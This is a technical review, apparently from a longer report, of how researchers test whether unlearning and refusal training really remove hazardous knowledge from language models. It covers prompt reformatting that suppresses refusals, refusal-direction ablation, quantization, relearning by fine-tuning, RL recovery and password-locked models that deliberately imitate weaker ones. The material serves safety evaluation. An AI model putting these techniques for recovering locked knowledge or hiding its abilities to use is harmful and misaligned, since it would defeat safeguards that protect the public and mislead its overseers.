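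Developers add filters partly because the model's own refusals are unreliable. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a filter catches 95% of the rest, only 1 in 2,000 dangerous requests succeeds. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is optimistic, because a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

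Filters are also easier to adjust than a model's weights. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often want. It expected these filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Security professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted, which would be awkward if the restriction existed only in the weights. For Opus 5.5, the company temporarily made the filters more cautious, so they also blocked more innocent requests.

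Filters give no protection against someone who has the weights, since that person can simply run the model without them.

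## Testing a locked model by questioning it

Before retraining a locked model, a tester can question it, first with plain questions and then in formats the developer may not have thought of. Proud and Fram did much of this with their harmless substitutes, on models of up to 8 billion weights. In their geography experiment, they trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about places, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker disabled the refusals.

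### Direct questions and rewordings

Both versions refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. The rate at which they fail to refuse similar questions is therefore probably below 2%, but that estimate holds only for questions asked in the same way.

Rewording the questions does not reliably improve a test of what a model knows. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) checked how well 20 measures distinguish models that have learned something from models that haven't. It used 30 small models whose training included certain invented authors from TOFU and 30 whose training did not, and calculated how often each measure ranked a model from the first group above one from the second. Chance would give 50%. Scoring answers by how much of their wording matched the true answers gave 72%, or 83% with paraphrases. Using the probability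 that the model assigns to the true answer gave 82%, but only 71% with paraphrases.

An attacker can also automate the search for a wording that works. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used such a search on 100 of WMDP's biology questions and raised the success rate from 21–32% with plain questions to 31–93%, depending on the unlearning method. The search had access to the right answer and could make thousands of attempts at each four-option question, so even a model that never had the knowledge might sometimes have picked the right letter. Running the same search on such a model would show how much of the increase comes from knowledge the unlearned models still have.

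### Multiple choice

A model that refuses an open question may answer it when it is multiple-choice. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions with and without answer options. These models had ordinary refusal training and no unlearning. Without the options, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. With the options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, both models almost never refused, and they answered the questions they had previously refused about as accurately as the rest.

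The instruction mattered more than the options. On questions that Llama usually refused but could answer, its probability of starting with a refusal was about 50% when it was given only the question and the options. Adding the instruction cut this to about 5%. Epifantsev and colleagues think that the model selects a letter before its tendency to refuse has built up. When they disabled the ten components of Llama that contributed most to its choice of letter, the probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Qwen showed no such rise, so the explanation is tentative.

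A tester needs both open questions, to see whether the model refuses, and multiple-choice questions, to see whether it knows the answer.

### Yes or no

Proud and Fram used a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, to propose candidate answers to each question. For the capital of Canada, it might propose Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They then asked the locked model a yes-or-no question about each candidate and counted as its choice the one for which "Yes" was most probable relative to "No". When the true answer was among the candidates, the locked models, which had refused every direct question, picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

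This suggests that the lock left most of the knowledge in place, but the method would not have helped an attacker. Over all 159 facts, including those where the weak model never proposed the true answer, the locked models were right 83.7% of the time, while the weak model's majority answer was right 85.2% of the time. The facts were too easy, since a model with 0.6 billion weights already knew most of them. A more convincing test would use facts for which the weak model can propose the true answer but cannot pick it out. Proud and Fram also mention that they had looked at some of their facts while planning the experiment.

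Proud and Fram got a starker result when they tried 24 versions of RMU, which scrambles a model's activations, on geography. In the eight versions with the deepest edits, ranking possible answers by how likely the model was to write them found the true one only 47–60% of the time, while ranking them by the probability of "Yes" found it every time. All 24 versions also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

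Models could also still recognise the right answer after an attack on their refusals. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and an attacker who has the weights can remove that direction without retraining the model. Proud and Fram tested a defence that tries to mislead the attacker about which direction to remove. Five of the 12 models given this defence and trained to refuse questions about invented film directors passed the initial checks. The attack then cut these five models' refusals from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. They named the right director in only 0–46% of their answers, against 57–61% for models without the defence, but still ranked the right director first among four candidates 94–99% of the time. The gap between naming and ranking is less informative than it looks, because the two scores come from different questions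 and the researchers selected attacks that kept the ranking score at 90% or more.

### A second turn

Users often dispute an answer or ask for another. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B a second try at the WMDP biology questions they had got wrong. The second try raised the scores of six versions trained with gradient ascent or NPO from about 25% to 59–72%, but raised the score of a version trained with RMU only from 27% to 32%.

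Guessing accounts for much of the rise. A model that gets a quarter of the questions right and then guesses among the three remaining options on the rest will reach 50%. The six versions did better than that, so they still had some of the knowledge. The RMU version changed its answer on only 18% of the questions it had got wrong, and if every change was a guess, its score would have reached about 31%. Its second answers therefore show almost no sign of the knowledge. Pan and Wang suspect that the model no longer responded properly to corrections. If so, the result doesn't show that it had forgotten the material.

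### Neighbouring skills

A tester also has to check what else the model has lost. In one of their attempts to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B while sparing Python and Bash, Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers and tested the model frequently. It solved 94% of the Perl problems before training, 45.5% at step 367, and 11.4% six steps later.

RepNoise, which pushes the activations on the target material towards random noise, was even more abrupt. In each of eight runs, a single step (the 27th or 28th) raised the share of Perl ability lost from 55–64% to 76–93%. Later versions also solved 20 to 25 percentage points fewer Bash problems. Such a drop is hard to predict by tracking the probability the model assigns to correct Perl code, although this takes much less compute than running programs. In NPO runs where that probability had fallen about as much, the model had lost only 8–15% of its Perl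 ability.

Editing a single layer made the decline gradual. In all five single-layer runs, Proud and Fram could afterwards find a saved version that had lost at least half its Perl ability with acceptable damage elsewhere. With three or more layers, they could do so in at most two of five runs. When they tried to stop all-layer training at the right moment while it was running, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before reaching the Perl target. They then added Bash to the retain set, and the same happened in all five new runs.

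Proud and Fram tested four ways of locating the weights or internal features that hold the target knowledge before editing them, which might avoid this problem. None clearly beat an untargeted edit. One lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to 66–70% before it began to damage knowledge of neighbouring film facts. Untargeted RMU could lower accuracy by about 70 points, but Proud and Fram did not check how much damage that did.

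### Rounding and compression

A developer may test a somewhat different model from the one people download. Training programs often store each weight as a 32-bit number, and developers usually release 16-bit copies. Many users then compress the weights to 4 bits each to fit the model on cheaper hardware. Every conversion rounds the weights, which can cancel the small changes that unlearning made.

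Rounding to bf16, a common 16-bit format, erases any change smaller than roughly 0.2–0.4% of a weight. In some of Proud and Fram's Perl runs, the 32-bit model in training appeared to have unlearned 2.3 to 7.2 times as much as the 16-bit copy they saved from it, measured by the probability of correct Perl code. The copy also ran with less precise arithmetic, which may explain part of the difference. Rounding can also erase an attacker's retraining if the steps are very small, but it is no defence because the attacker can use larger steps.

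Compression to 4 bits is much coarser. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the simplest version, which rounds each weight w in a group to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the group is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 9. At 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change is lost. At 8 bits, they round to about 4.7 and 9.4, so the change is kept.

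Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods meant to protect other knowledge kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit compression. The table shows the scores on Harry Potter for NPO with extra training on the retain set.

| Version | Reciting the books | Questions about the books | Material to keep |
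|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Unlearned | 0.4 | 13.4 | 58.6 |
| Unlearned, 8-bit | 0.9 | 14.0 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 66.0 | 31.9 | 53.2 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

Most of what the compressed model regained was the ability to recite the books, which hardly matters for hazardous knowledge. On questions about the books, it scored only slightly higher than a model never trained on them.

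Yuan and Yuan (2026) narrow the finding further in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, tracing much of it to the training code. Five of the seven public repositories they examined store the weights in bf16 when training on a single chip and round them after every step. Most updates are so small that rounding erases them. In the code behind two widely used benchmarks, including the MUSE code that Zhang and colleagues used, 83–95% of the weights never changed. Nearly all the surviving changes were in weights close to zero, which some 4-bit methods turn back into zero.

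Yuan and Yuan then changed only the rounding, making it go up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that small steps add up correctly on average. On MUSE's news articles, the recitation score after 4-bit compression fell from 30.2 to 0.09. Both versions had trained for too long by that point, but the difference remained when the researchers stopped earlier. Compression then raised the score by about 25 points with the old rounding and 2 with the new. Unlearning also damages other knowledge more with the new rounding, so a developer who adopts it has to retune the training.

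The type of compression also matters. Two popular 4-bit methods restored hardly any of the recited text when they rounded weights in groups of 128. *DurableUn* (2026) reports recovery on TOFU at 4 bits and none at 8, but only when the unlearning is stored in a small add-on to the model. A model with the add-on merged in behaved differently. *KUDA* (2026), however, found no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP.

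There is little sign that compression recovers hazardous knowledge in particular. Yuan and Yuan measured a score of 34.0% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before compression and 33.4% after it. On the biology questions, *RepSelect* (2026) found no unlearning method for which compression recovered more than fine-tuning did. The test is still worth running, because it takes very little work and many people will use the compressed model. It needs a control, since compression affects all of a model's answers. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts a rise on the forget set as recovery only if a matched set of other questions doesn't shift by a similar amount. Lee and colleagues point out that compression can also make a model write worse, which lowers its score on forbidden questions and can be mistaken for better forgetting.

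### Why a broken model can pass for a safe one

Plain gradient ascent ruined the model in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, as it had in the Harry Potter tests of RULE, and only for that reason did its unlearning seem to survive compression perfectly. A model that writes only gibberish passes every test of leakage, because it reveals nothing when a tester rewords a question, offers answer options or asks again.

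Testing other abilities exposes a model as badly broken as this one. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, add a check on the model's internals, which is meant to distinguish a targeted change from general breakdown. It uses three collections of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. For each collection, it measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight:

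Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

L is the model's prediction error on a passage and θᵢ is one weight. The shift caused by unlearning is the size of the difference between the old and new lists of F values, as a percentage of the size of the old list. TRIAGE then sorts models into four classes:

- **No change:** all three shifts are below 1.5%.
- **General breakdown:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two.
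- **Partly targeted:** the shift on the forget set is larger than the shift on related text.
- **Mostly collateral:** the shift on related text is at least as large as the shift on the forget set.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for four of them. The last two columns show how much accuracy fell, as a share of the original score, on WMDP and on three related MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security).

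| Method | Shift, forget set | Shift, related text | Shift, general text | Class | Fall on WMDP | Fall on related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.93% | No change | 0.6% | 0% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Partly targeted | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | Mostly collateral | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | General breakdown | 55.1% | 57.4% |

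Of the four methods, gradient ascent lowered the WMDP score the most, so someone who looked only at that score would choose it. It would also look good in a relearning test, because the model was too damaged to regain much, whereas RMU's score recovered readily. A model also regains nothing if unlearning never changed it.

TRIAGE is more convincing as a detector of breakdown than as a measure of precision. Large shifts on general text accompanied large losses of general ability. But across the 12 methods, the gap between the shifts on forbidden and related text was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in test scores (−0.13). NPO, for example, changed the model more on related text than on forbidden text, but lowered the related scores less. The larger shift could reflect damage that the test questions missed, or a harmless internal change. A method's class also depends on the model,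 since RMU counts as no change on Qwen3-32B and as mostly collateral on Zephyr-7B. A large shift also does not show that knowledge has been removed, because hiding it can change the same sensitivities.

### What a pass is worth

If a model passes all these tests and still works well otherwise, ordinary users who can only send it prompts are unlikely to extract the knowledge, provided the tests covered the ways people will really ask. A pass in the Yes-or-No format is stronger evidence than many more refusals of direct questions, because several models could still recognize the answer when they could not or would not produce it.

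A pass is much weaker evidence of what remains in the weights. Lee and colleagues propose an internal test that copies the unlearned model's activations into the original model and checks whether the original can still produce the fact from them. This distinguished models with and without the knowledge 97% of the time, better than any of the 19 other measures. However, the test needs a model trained without the forget set for comparison, which developers rarely have for hazardous knowledge.

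Even a clean result may offer very little protection against someone who holds the weights. Proud and Fram's five single-layer Perl edits all met the limits on damage to Python and Bash, but after retraining on eight examples, each regained at least half of the lost ability.

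## Recovering locked knowledge by supervised fine-tuning

Anyone who can retrain a locked model can fine-tune it until the withheld knowledge returns, without needing clever prompts. Researchers simulate this attack with relearning tests. The results are easy to misread, because fine-tuning may recover knowledge the model already had or teach it something new.

### Old knowledge or new?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish recovering knowledge from teaching it again. They split the facts that a model was supposed to lose into two groups, so that the facts in one group could not be inferred from those in the other. They then fine-tuned the model on the first group and tested it only on the second. If the facts were strangers' birthdays, for example, training on fifty of them could not teach the model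 the fifty-first. If the model then got the fifty-first right, that information must have been in its weights before the fine-tuning.

This fine-tuning restored 88% of the original accuracy on facts that models had learned in pretraining. The facts used for training did not need to share a subject with the facts recovered. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger restored answers about business by training on subjects such as chemistry.

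As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave the examples from their attacks to a model that had never seen TOFU's forgotten authors, and it named none of them. Unlearned models given the same examples named up to 80% of the authors in one set of runs.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran this control with three kinds of training text. The results below for Llama 3.2 3B show extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 for how readily a model completes the answers it was supposed to forget.

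| Model | Before retraining | After the retain set | After the forget set | After both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

The control's score barely changed, even when it was trained on the forget set, so nearly all of the RMU model's rise to 0.755 must be recovered knowledge. Training on either half of the data alone had little effect, so a tester who tried only one half would have concluded that RMU held up fairly well.

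### Recovered share

Raw scores are hard to compare between models that started at different levels. The recovered share is the part of the lost accuracy that an attack brings back:

recovered share = (after − locked) / (original − locked)

The recovered share is 0% if the attack leaves the model's score unchanged and 100% if it restores the original score. For example, Chen and colleagues used RMU to lower Qwen2.5 14B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised the score to 55.2%, so the recovered share is (55.2 − 47.9) / (58.3 − 47.9), or 70%.

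Deeb and Roger's 88% is a percentage of the model's original accuracy, so it differs from the recovered share, which is the percentage of the accuracy lost to locking that fine-tuning restores. If a model scored 80% originally and 30% when locked, recovering 88% of its original accuracy would bring its score to about 70%, which is a recovered share of 81%.

The formula's result is only as reliable as the locked score used to calculate it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.2 3B forget facts about celebrities, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. They also tried retraining it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The original score was 91.9% and the locked score was 0%. These scores give the following recovered shares.

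| Unlearning method | After a tenth of the forget set | After three-tenths | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 74% | 80% | 18% |
| RMU | 57% | 82% | 16% |
| DPO | 34% | 51% | 17% |
| NPO | 20% | 20% | 20% |

(DPO, direct preference optimization, trains a model to prefer one of two given answers.)

But Yang and colleagues report a locked score of 0% even though they stop the unlearning once accuracy has fallen to 33%, the level of random guessing. They apparently then test only the questions that the model gets wrong. A model with no knowledge that guessed again on those questions would score about 33%, which would count as a recovered share of 36%. The 80% for gradient ascent is still strong evidence of recovery, but the NPO row and the whole Alpaca column are not. The tests also look small, since a score such as 52.63% would result from 10 right answers out of 19.

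### How little training it takes

The finding that fine-tuning could recover locked knowledge was still new in 2024. Hu, Fu and colleagues, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, even though the new training text didn't contain it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned models unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures.

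Fine-tuning can also undo newer unlearning methods. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) tested three of them on Zephyr-7B: RMU, the paper's own method K-FADE, and ELM, which steers the model towards fluent but harmless replies. All three lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64% to about 30%, but 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. For RMU and ELM, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore the original score.

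Skills also come back quickly. Proud and Fram at least half undid some edits with only eight examples. That is too few to learn Perl from, so those edits must have left most of the skill in place.

Some methods look robust under one group of settings and fail under another. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, matters most. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked ten earlier defences at five learning rates, stopping when the model passed 60% on WMDP biology or after about 510 steps. The table shows the number of steps needed for some of the models, all versions of Llama 3.1 8B. TAR is a defence built specifically to resist retraining.

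| Model | Score before | Lowest learning rate | Five times higher | Thirty times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never unlearned | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, TAR looks excellent, with a recovered share of 9%. At five times that rate, it passes 60% in 126 steps. All ten defences passed 60% at the highest rate, so none survived the full search. (The researchers' own new defence did, by making training break down, but they also show how an attacker can undo it.)

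The first row shows why a test needs the original model as a control. That model had never been unlearned, yet the same fine-tuning raised its score from 48% to over 60%, so the training must have taught it something, whether biology or merely how to handle the questions. The usual formula therefore gives RMU an absurd recovered share of 164% at the middle rate [(62.5 − 25.9) / (48.2 − 25.9)]. Replacing the original's starting score with its retrained score of 65.1% lowers the share to 93%, though the two final scores are close partly because training stopped at the same mark. The number of steps is a more informative comparison, and at this rate the RMU model needed only ten more than the original.

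One of the ten defences was a model from O'Brien and colleagues, who had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining text. It needed 126 steps at the highest learning rate to reach 60%, compared with 20 to 66 for the unlearned models above. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it suggests that unlearned models return to 60% faster than a model can get there by learning the material for the first time.

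### When an attack fails

Recovery can also fail if the learning rate is too high. Proud and Fram tried 20 combinations of learning rate and number of examples on one of their Perl edits, with three runs of each. In seven combinations, including all four at the highest rate, at least one run showed no measurable recovery. With eight examples and the lowest rate, the model recovered some of its Perl while its weights were stored as 32-bit numbers, but it lost 82% of that gain when they were converted to 16-bit. A tester who tried only that setting and checked only the 16-bit version might have concluded that the edit was nearly permanent.

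A failed attack means little unless the same attack works on a model known to be recoverable. For this reason, Proud and Fram did not attack a small model after editing the components that seemed to hold facts about films. Their attacks had recovered less than half of what plain RMU removed from the same model.

In another experiment, they edited a model's internal features associated with Harry Potter or the Republic of Ireland. These edits resisted attacks that restored the knowledge in most of the comparable RMU models. Several edits to randomly chosen features also resisted, so the results do not show that choosing the right features helped. The edited models learned five of eight newly invented facts, compared with six of eight for the original, so their resistance was not due to a general inability to learn.

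### Does the training text have to be related?

The results so far seem to conflict on how much the subject of the training text matters. Łucki and colleagues recovered knowledge with unrelated examples, and McKinney and colleagues did it with Wikipedia. But in BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that shares some researchers with Hu and colleagues' study, texts closer to the forgotten subject appeared to recover more. For Harry Potter, the closest text described Harry himself, the next described wizards and magic in general, and the last was "Lorem ipsum", the fake Latin that designers use as filler.

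Yoon and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The collections differed in size, so one pass through a larger one gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When they allowed the same number of steps for each text and took the best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. Fake Latin recovered knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry did.

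This result calls for some caution because the score measures how much of the original model's wording reappears in the answers, and a model can regain that wording without regaining the facts.

Their main experiment avoids this by counting an answer only if it contains the exact name of an invented author. The forgotten questions all ask for a full name, such as that of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They then retrained the model on one of two sets of examples:

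- **Same subject, different wording:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- **Same wording, different subject:** questions asking for the full names of other authors, such as the one born in Taipei.

In one set of runs, the second kind recovered 80% of the names after 23 steps. The first kind recovered none, even though it contains the forgotten author's name and birthplace in the reverse order.

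Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the stock phrases in TOFU's answers, which tend to begin with something like "The full name of the author is". Because such a phrase recurs across answers, unlearning lowers its probability more than that of any particular name. The model loses the ability to start the sentence but still has the name that would complete it. Training on other authors restores that ability, so the model can produce the forgotten name again.

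They tested this by writing the start of the answer for the model. Without further training, it then supplied the right name about 90% of the time. KARU's results had suggested this weakness, since mainly the first fragment of each name changed. If this explanation is right, unlearning with varied questions should also last longer, and it did. When the researchers paraphrased the questions before unlearning and ran enough unlearning steps, the names did not return.

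The same pattern appeared with knowledge from pretraining. Yoon and colleagues made Llama 2 7B forget some Harry Potter trivia, then trained it on similarly worded questions about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and others. Its answers on Harry Potter recovered strongly, sometimes to the original level or above. Training on descriptions of Harry and his friends recovered little, even though the descriptions contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions.

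Their evidence on WMDP is weaker. They made Zephyr-7B forget a passage about two human enzymes, ACE and ACE2, and then trained it on a nonsense version of the passage, in which an enzyme "is found on the surface of" kayaks and astrolabes. That restored nearly all the knowledge in about 24 steps. But the nonsense version mentions ACE by name, along with ions and cells, so it shares some of the original's subject as well as its grammar. In addition, the five test questions concern ordinary biochemistry.

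The unlearning method must matter as well as the wording of the training text, because Wikipedia text fully restored the RMU and ELM models but restored K-FADE's less well. Chen and colleagues suggest why. In each layer, a weight multiplies one of the incoming activations, and the size of its training update is proportional to that activation. If the activation is zero for every example in the training text, the weight does not change. An unlearning edit in weights used only for the forbidden subject would therefore survive training on anything else, while training on almost any text could change an edit spread over weights that the model uses for everything.

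RMU seems to be an edit of the second kind, at least in some models. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, training on the retain set after RMU raised extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412, almost exactly as much as training on the forget set did. Chen and colleagues caution that their argument is only approximate. It also weakens when an attacker has forbidden examples too, because these activate the protected weights again.

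Training on unrelated text can also help recover knowledge by restoring a damaged model's ability to write sentences, which lets it output more of the knowledge it contains. Gradient ascent had left the 1B model with a general ability score of 0.20, and training on the retain set brought it back to 0.60.

The two sides of the dispute therefore meant different things by "unrelated". A chemistry exam has nothing to do with business, but it looks just like a business exam. Recovery probably depends on whether the model processes the new text using the weights that unlearning changed. Text worded like the forgotten material reliably involves those weights, and with a method as diffuse as RMU, much ordinary prose does too. A careful tester would try several kinds of text, including mixtures, and report the best recovery.

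### Locks trained by reinforcement learning

The main tests of RULE, PURGE and KARU query the finished model without retraining it. They do not show whether a locked model would still refuse to discuss Stephen King after a few steps of fine-tuning, so the best available evidence comes from refusals trained in other ways.

Yoon and colleagues compared gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU with two kinds of refusal training: DPO and supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies, which is much like RULE's warm start. The refusal-trained models stopped giving the forbidden names sooner, but they recovered almost completely within a few steps of retraining. The models trained with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less. In the celebrity tests by Yang and colleagues, DPO did better than gradient ascent and RMU on Llama but worse than NPO, so the ranking may depend on the model and the data.

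Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about invented film directors, using either plain refusal training or a version hardened against attackers who delete the activation direction that controls refusal. The hardened models kept 89% to almost 100% of their refusals under that attack, while the plain ones kept none. Hardening made no visible difference against fine-tuning, since eight steps, the smallest amount tested, removed the refusals from all six models.

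There are theoretical reasons to expect a lock like RULE's to be fragile. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of a wanted behaviour, such as refusing. It includes a "rebound" term that pushes the model back towards what it did before. In the simplest version, the pull against refusing is:

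P · (p₁² + p₂² + …)

P is the probability that the model refuses, and the ps are the probabilities of its possible next words when it is going to refuse. If a model refuses 99% of the time and always starts with the same word, the pull is 0.99. If it has ten equally likely first words, the sum of the squared ps is 0.1 and the pull is about 0.1. By this reasoning, a lock that relies on one stock phrase should be easier to remove than one with varied refusals. RULE trains the model to use stock phrases. The formula also predicts that unlocking will start slowly if the model almost always refuses, because the whole effect is multiplied by P(1 − P), which is small when P is near 1.

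Huang and colleagues studied safety training and sentiment, not unlearned facts, and the formula relies on assumptions about how training on one text affects another. But the formula depends on the model's current behaviour, not on how the model acquired that behaviour, so it should apply to a lock trained by RL.

RL also tends to change a model's weights less than supervised fine-tuning does, which leaves an attacker with less to reverse. But a small change is only weak evidence that the knowledge will be easy to recover. Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues found that distance from the original weights correlated at only −0.36 with the amount of recovery. A score based on which weights had moved had a much stronger correlation, −0.78.

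Researchers should run the test. RWKU provides many separate facts about each celebrity, so a researcher could take the facts about Stephen King, remove any that can be inferred from one another, retrain a RULE or KARU model on half of the rest, and ask it about the other half. The models are small, and the experiment would probably take less compute than training the locks did.

### Why a fine-tuning service can restore the lock

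A company that sells fine-tuning could try to screen out dangerous training examples, but the experiments on wording suggest this would be difficult. A filter that searches for the forbidden subject would pass harmless questions that resemble the forgotten ones. Yoon and colleagues point out that rejecting all such questions would also annoy legitimate customers.

The company has another option, which is to let the customer's training undo the lock and then put it back. McKinney and colleagues tested this with K-FADE. Their method changes the weights by a multiple of:

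G⁻¹ · g

Here g is the direction that most quickly raises the model's error on the forget set, and G measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's output on the retain set. Dividing by G shrinks the changes that would alter that output most. Suppose two weights are equally useful for forgetting, but the output on the retain set is 100 times as sensitive to the first. K-FADE then moves the first weight a hundredth as far as the second. The real G is too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers use an approximation.

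They made the whole change in eight large steps, four for biology and four for cybersecurity. The company can store the total change, which is just a list of numbers, and add it to any customer's model:

repaired weights = customer's weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

If unlearning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.47 and the customer's training then moved it to 0.49, the company adds the unlearning change of −0.03 again and gets 0.46. This takes one addition per weight and no further training. Reapplying the change lowered the WMDP biology score again, even for a model that had trained on part of the forget set. The method worked less well with the changes made by RMU and ELM.

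Adding the change back also restores its side effects, but K-FADE's are fairly small. On 30,000 ordinary instructions, K-FADE shifted the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM.

All of this depends on the company adding the change back after every round of a customer's training. Whoever retrains an open-weight model controls that step and has no reason to add the change back. Even if the developer had applied the change twice before release, that person could keep training until it no longer had any effect. McKinney and colleagues therefore say that K-FADE does not effectively defend open-weight models.

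## Recovering locked abilities by rewarding correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs good answers for the model to imitate, and a tester doesn't always have them. The model may be better at the task than anyone who could write examples, or the examples may be too dangerous to write down. Often the tester can still score an answer. In a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, for example, the organisers hide a string in a computer system, and a model that produces the string has succeeded, even if nobody on the testing team could have found it. The tester can then use RL to reward correct answers, just as the developer may have used it to reward refusals.

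### How often the model has to be right

As with RULE's refusals, a group of answers that are all wrong gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. If a locked model is right with probability p on each try, the chance that a group of G answers contains at least one right answer is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

For a model that is right once in 100 tries, a group of 8 gives 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%.

| How often the model is right | Groups of 8 with a right answer | Groups of 64 with a right answer |
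|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Larger groups waste fewer answers, but they don't reduce the number of answers the tester must sample per success, which is about 100 when the model is right 1 time in 100. The start is the hardest part, because each reinforced success makes the next one more likely. A model that improves from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 goes from learning something in 8% of its groups of eight to learning something in 57%. A model that starts at 1 in 10,000 may never start improving within the tester's budget.

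The table assumes the model has the same chance of getting each question right. A model that gets the same 1% of the questions right every time and the rest wrong also averages 1 in 100, but it learns nothing, because every group of answers is either all right or all wrong.

On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 90% of its groups of eight answers contain at least one right answer. Training has plenty of right answers to reward, but they are lucky guesses, so the tester has to measure recovery on questions that weren't used in training, as in a relearning test.

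### Models that need a password

To test a recovery method, researchers need a locked model whose hidden ability they can measure. Greenblatt and colleagues made one by training a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. Most of the training prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so that only the right one would unlock good answers.

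The researchers know the password, so they can compare the abilities an attack recovers with the model's actual abilities. All the tasks were harmless.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Model it imitates without the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B |
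| MMLU (multiple choice) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B |

### Recovery from a few examples

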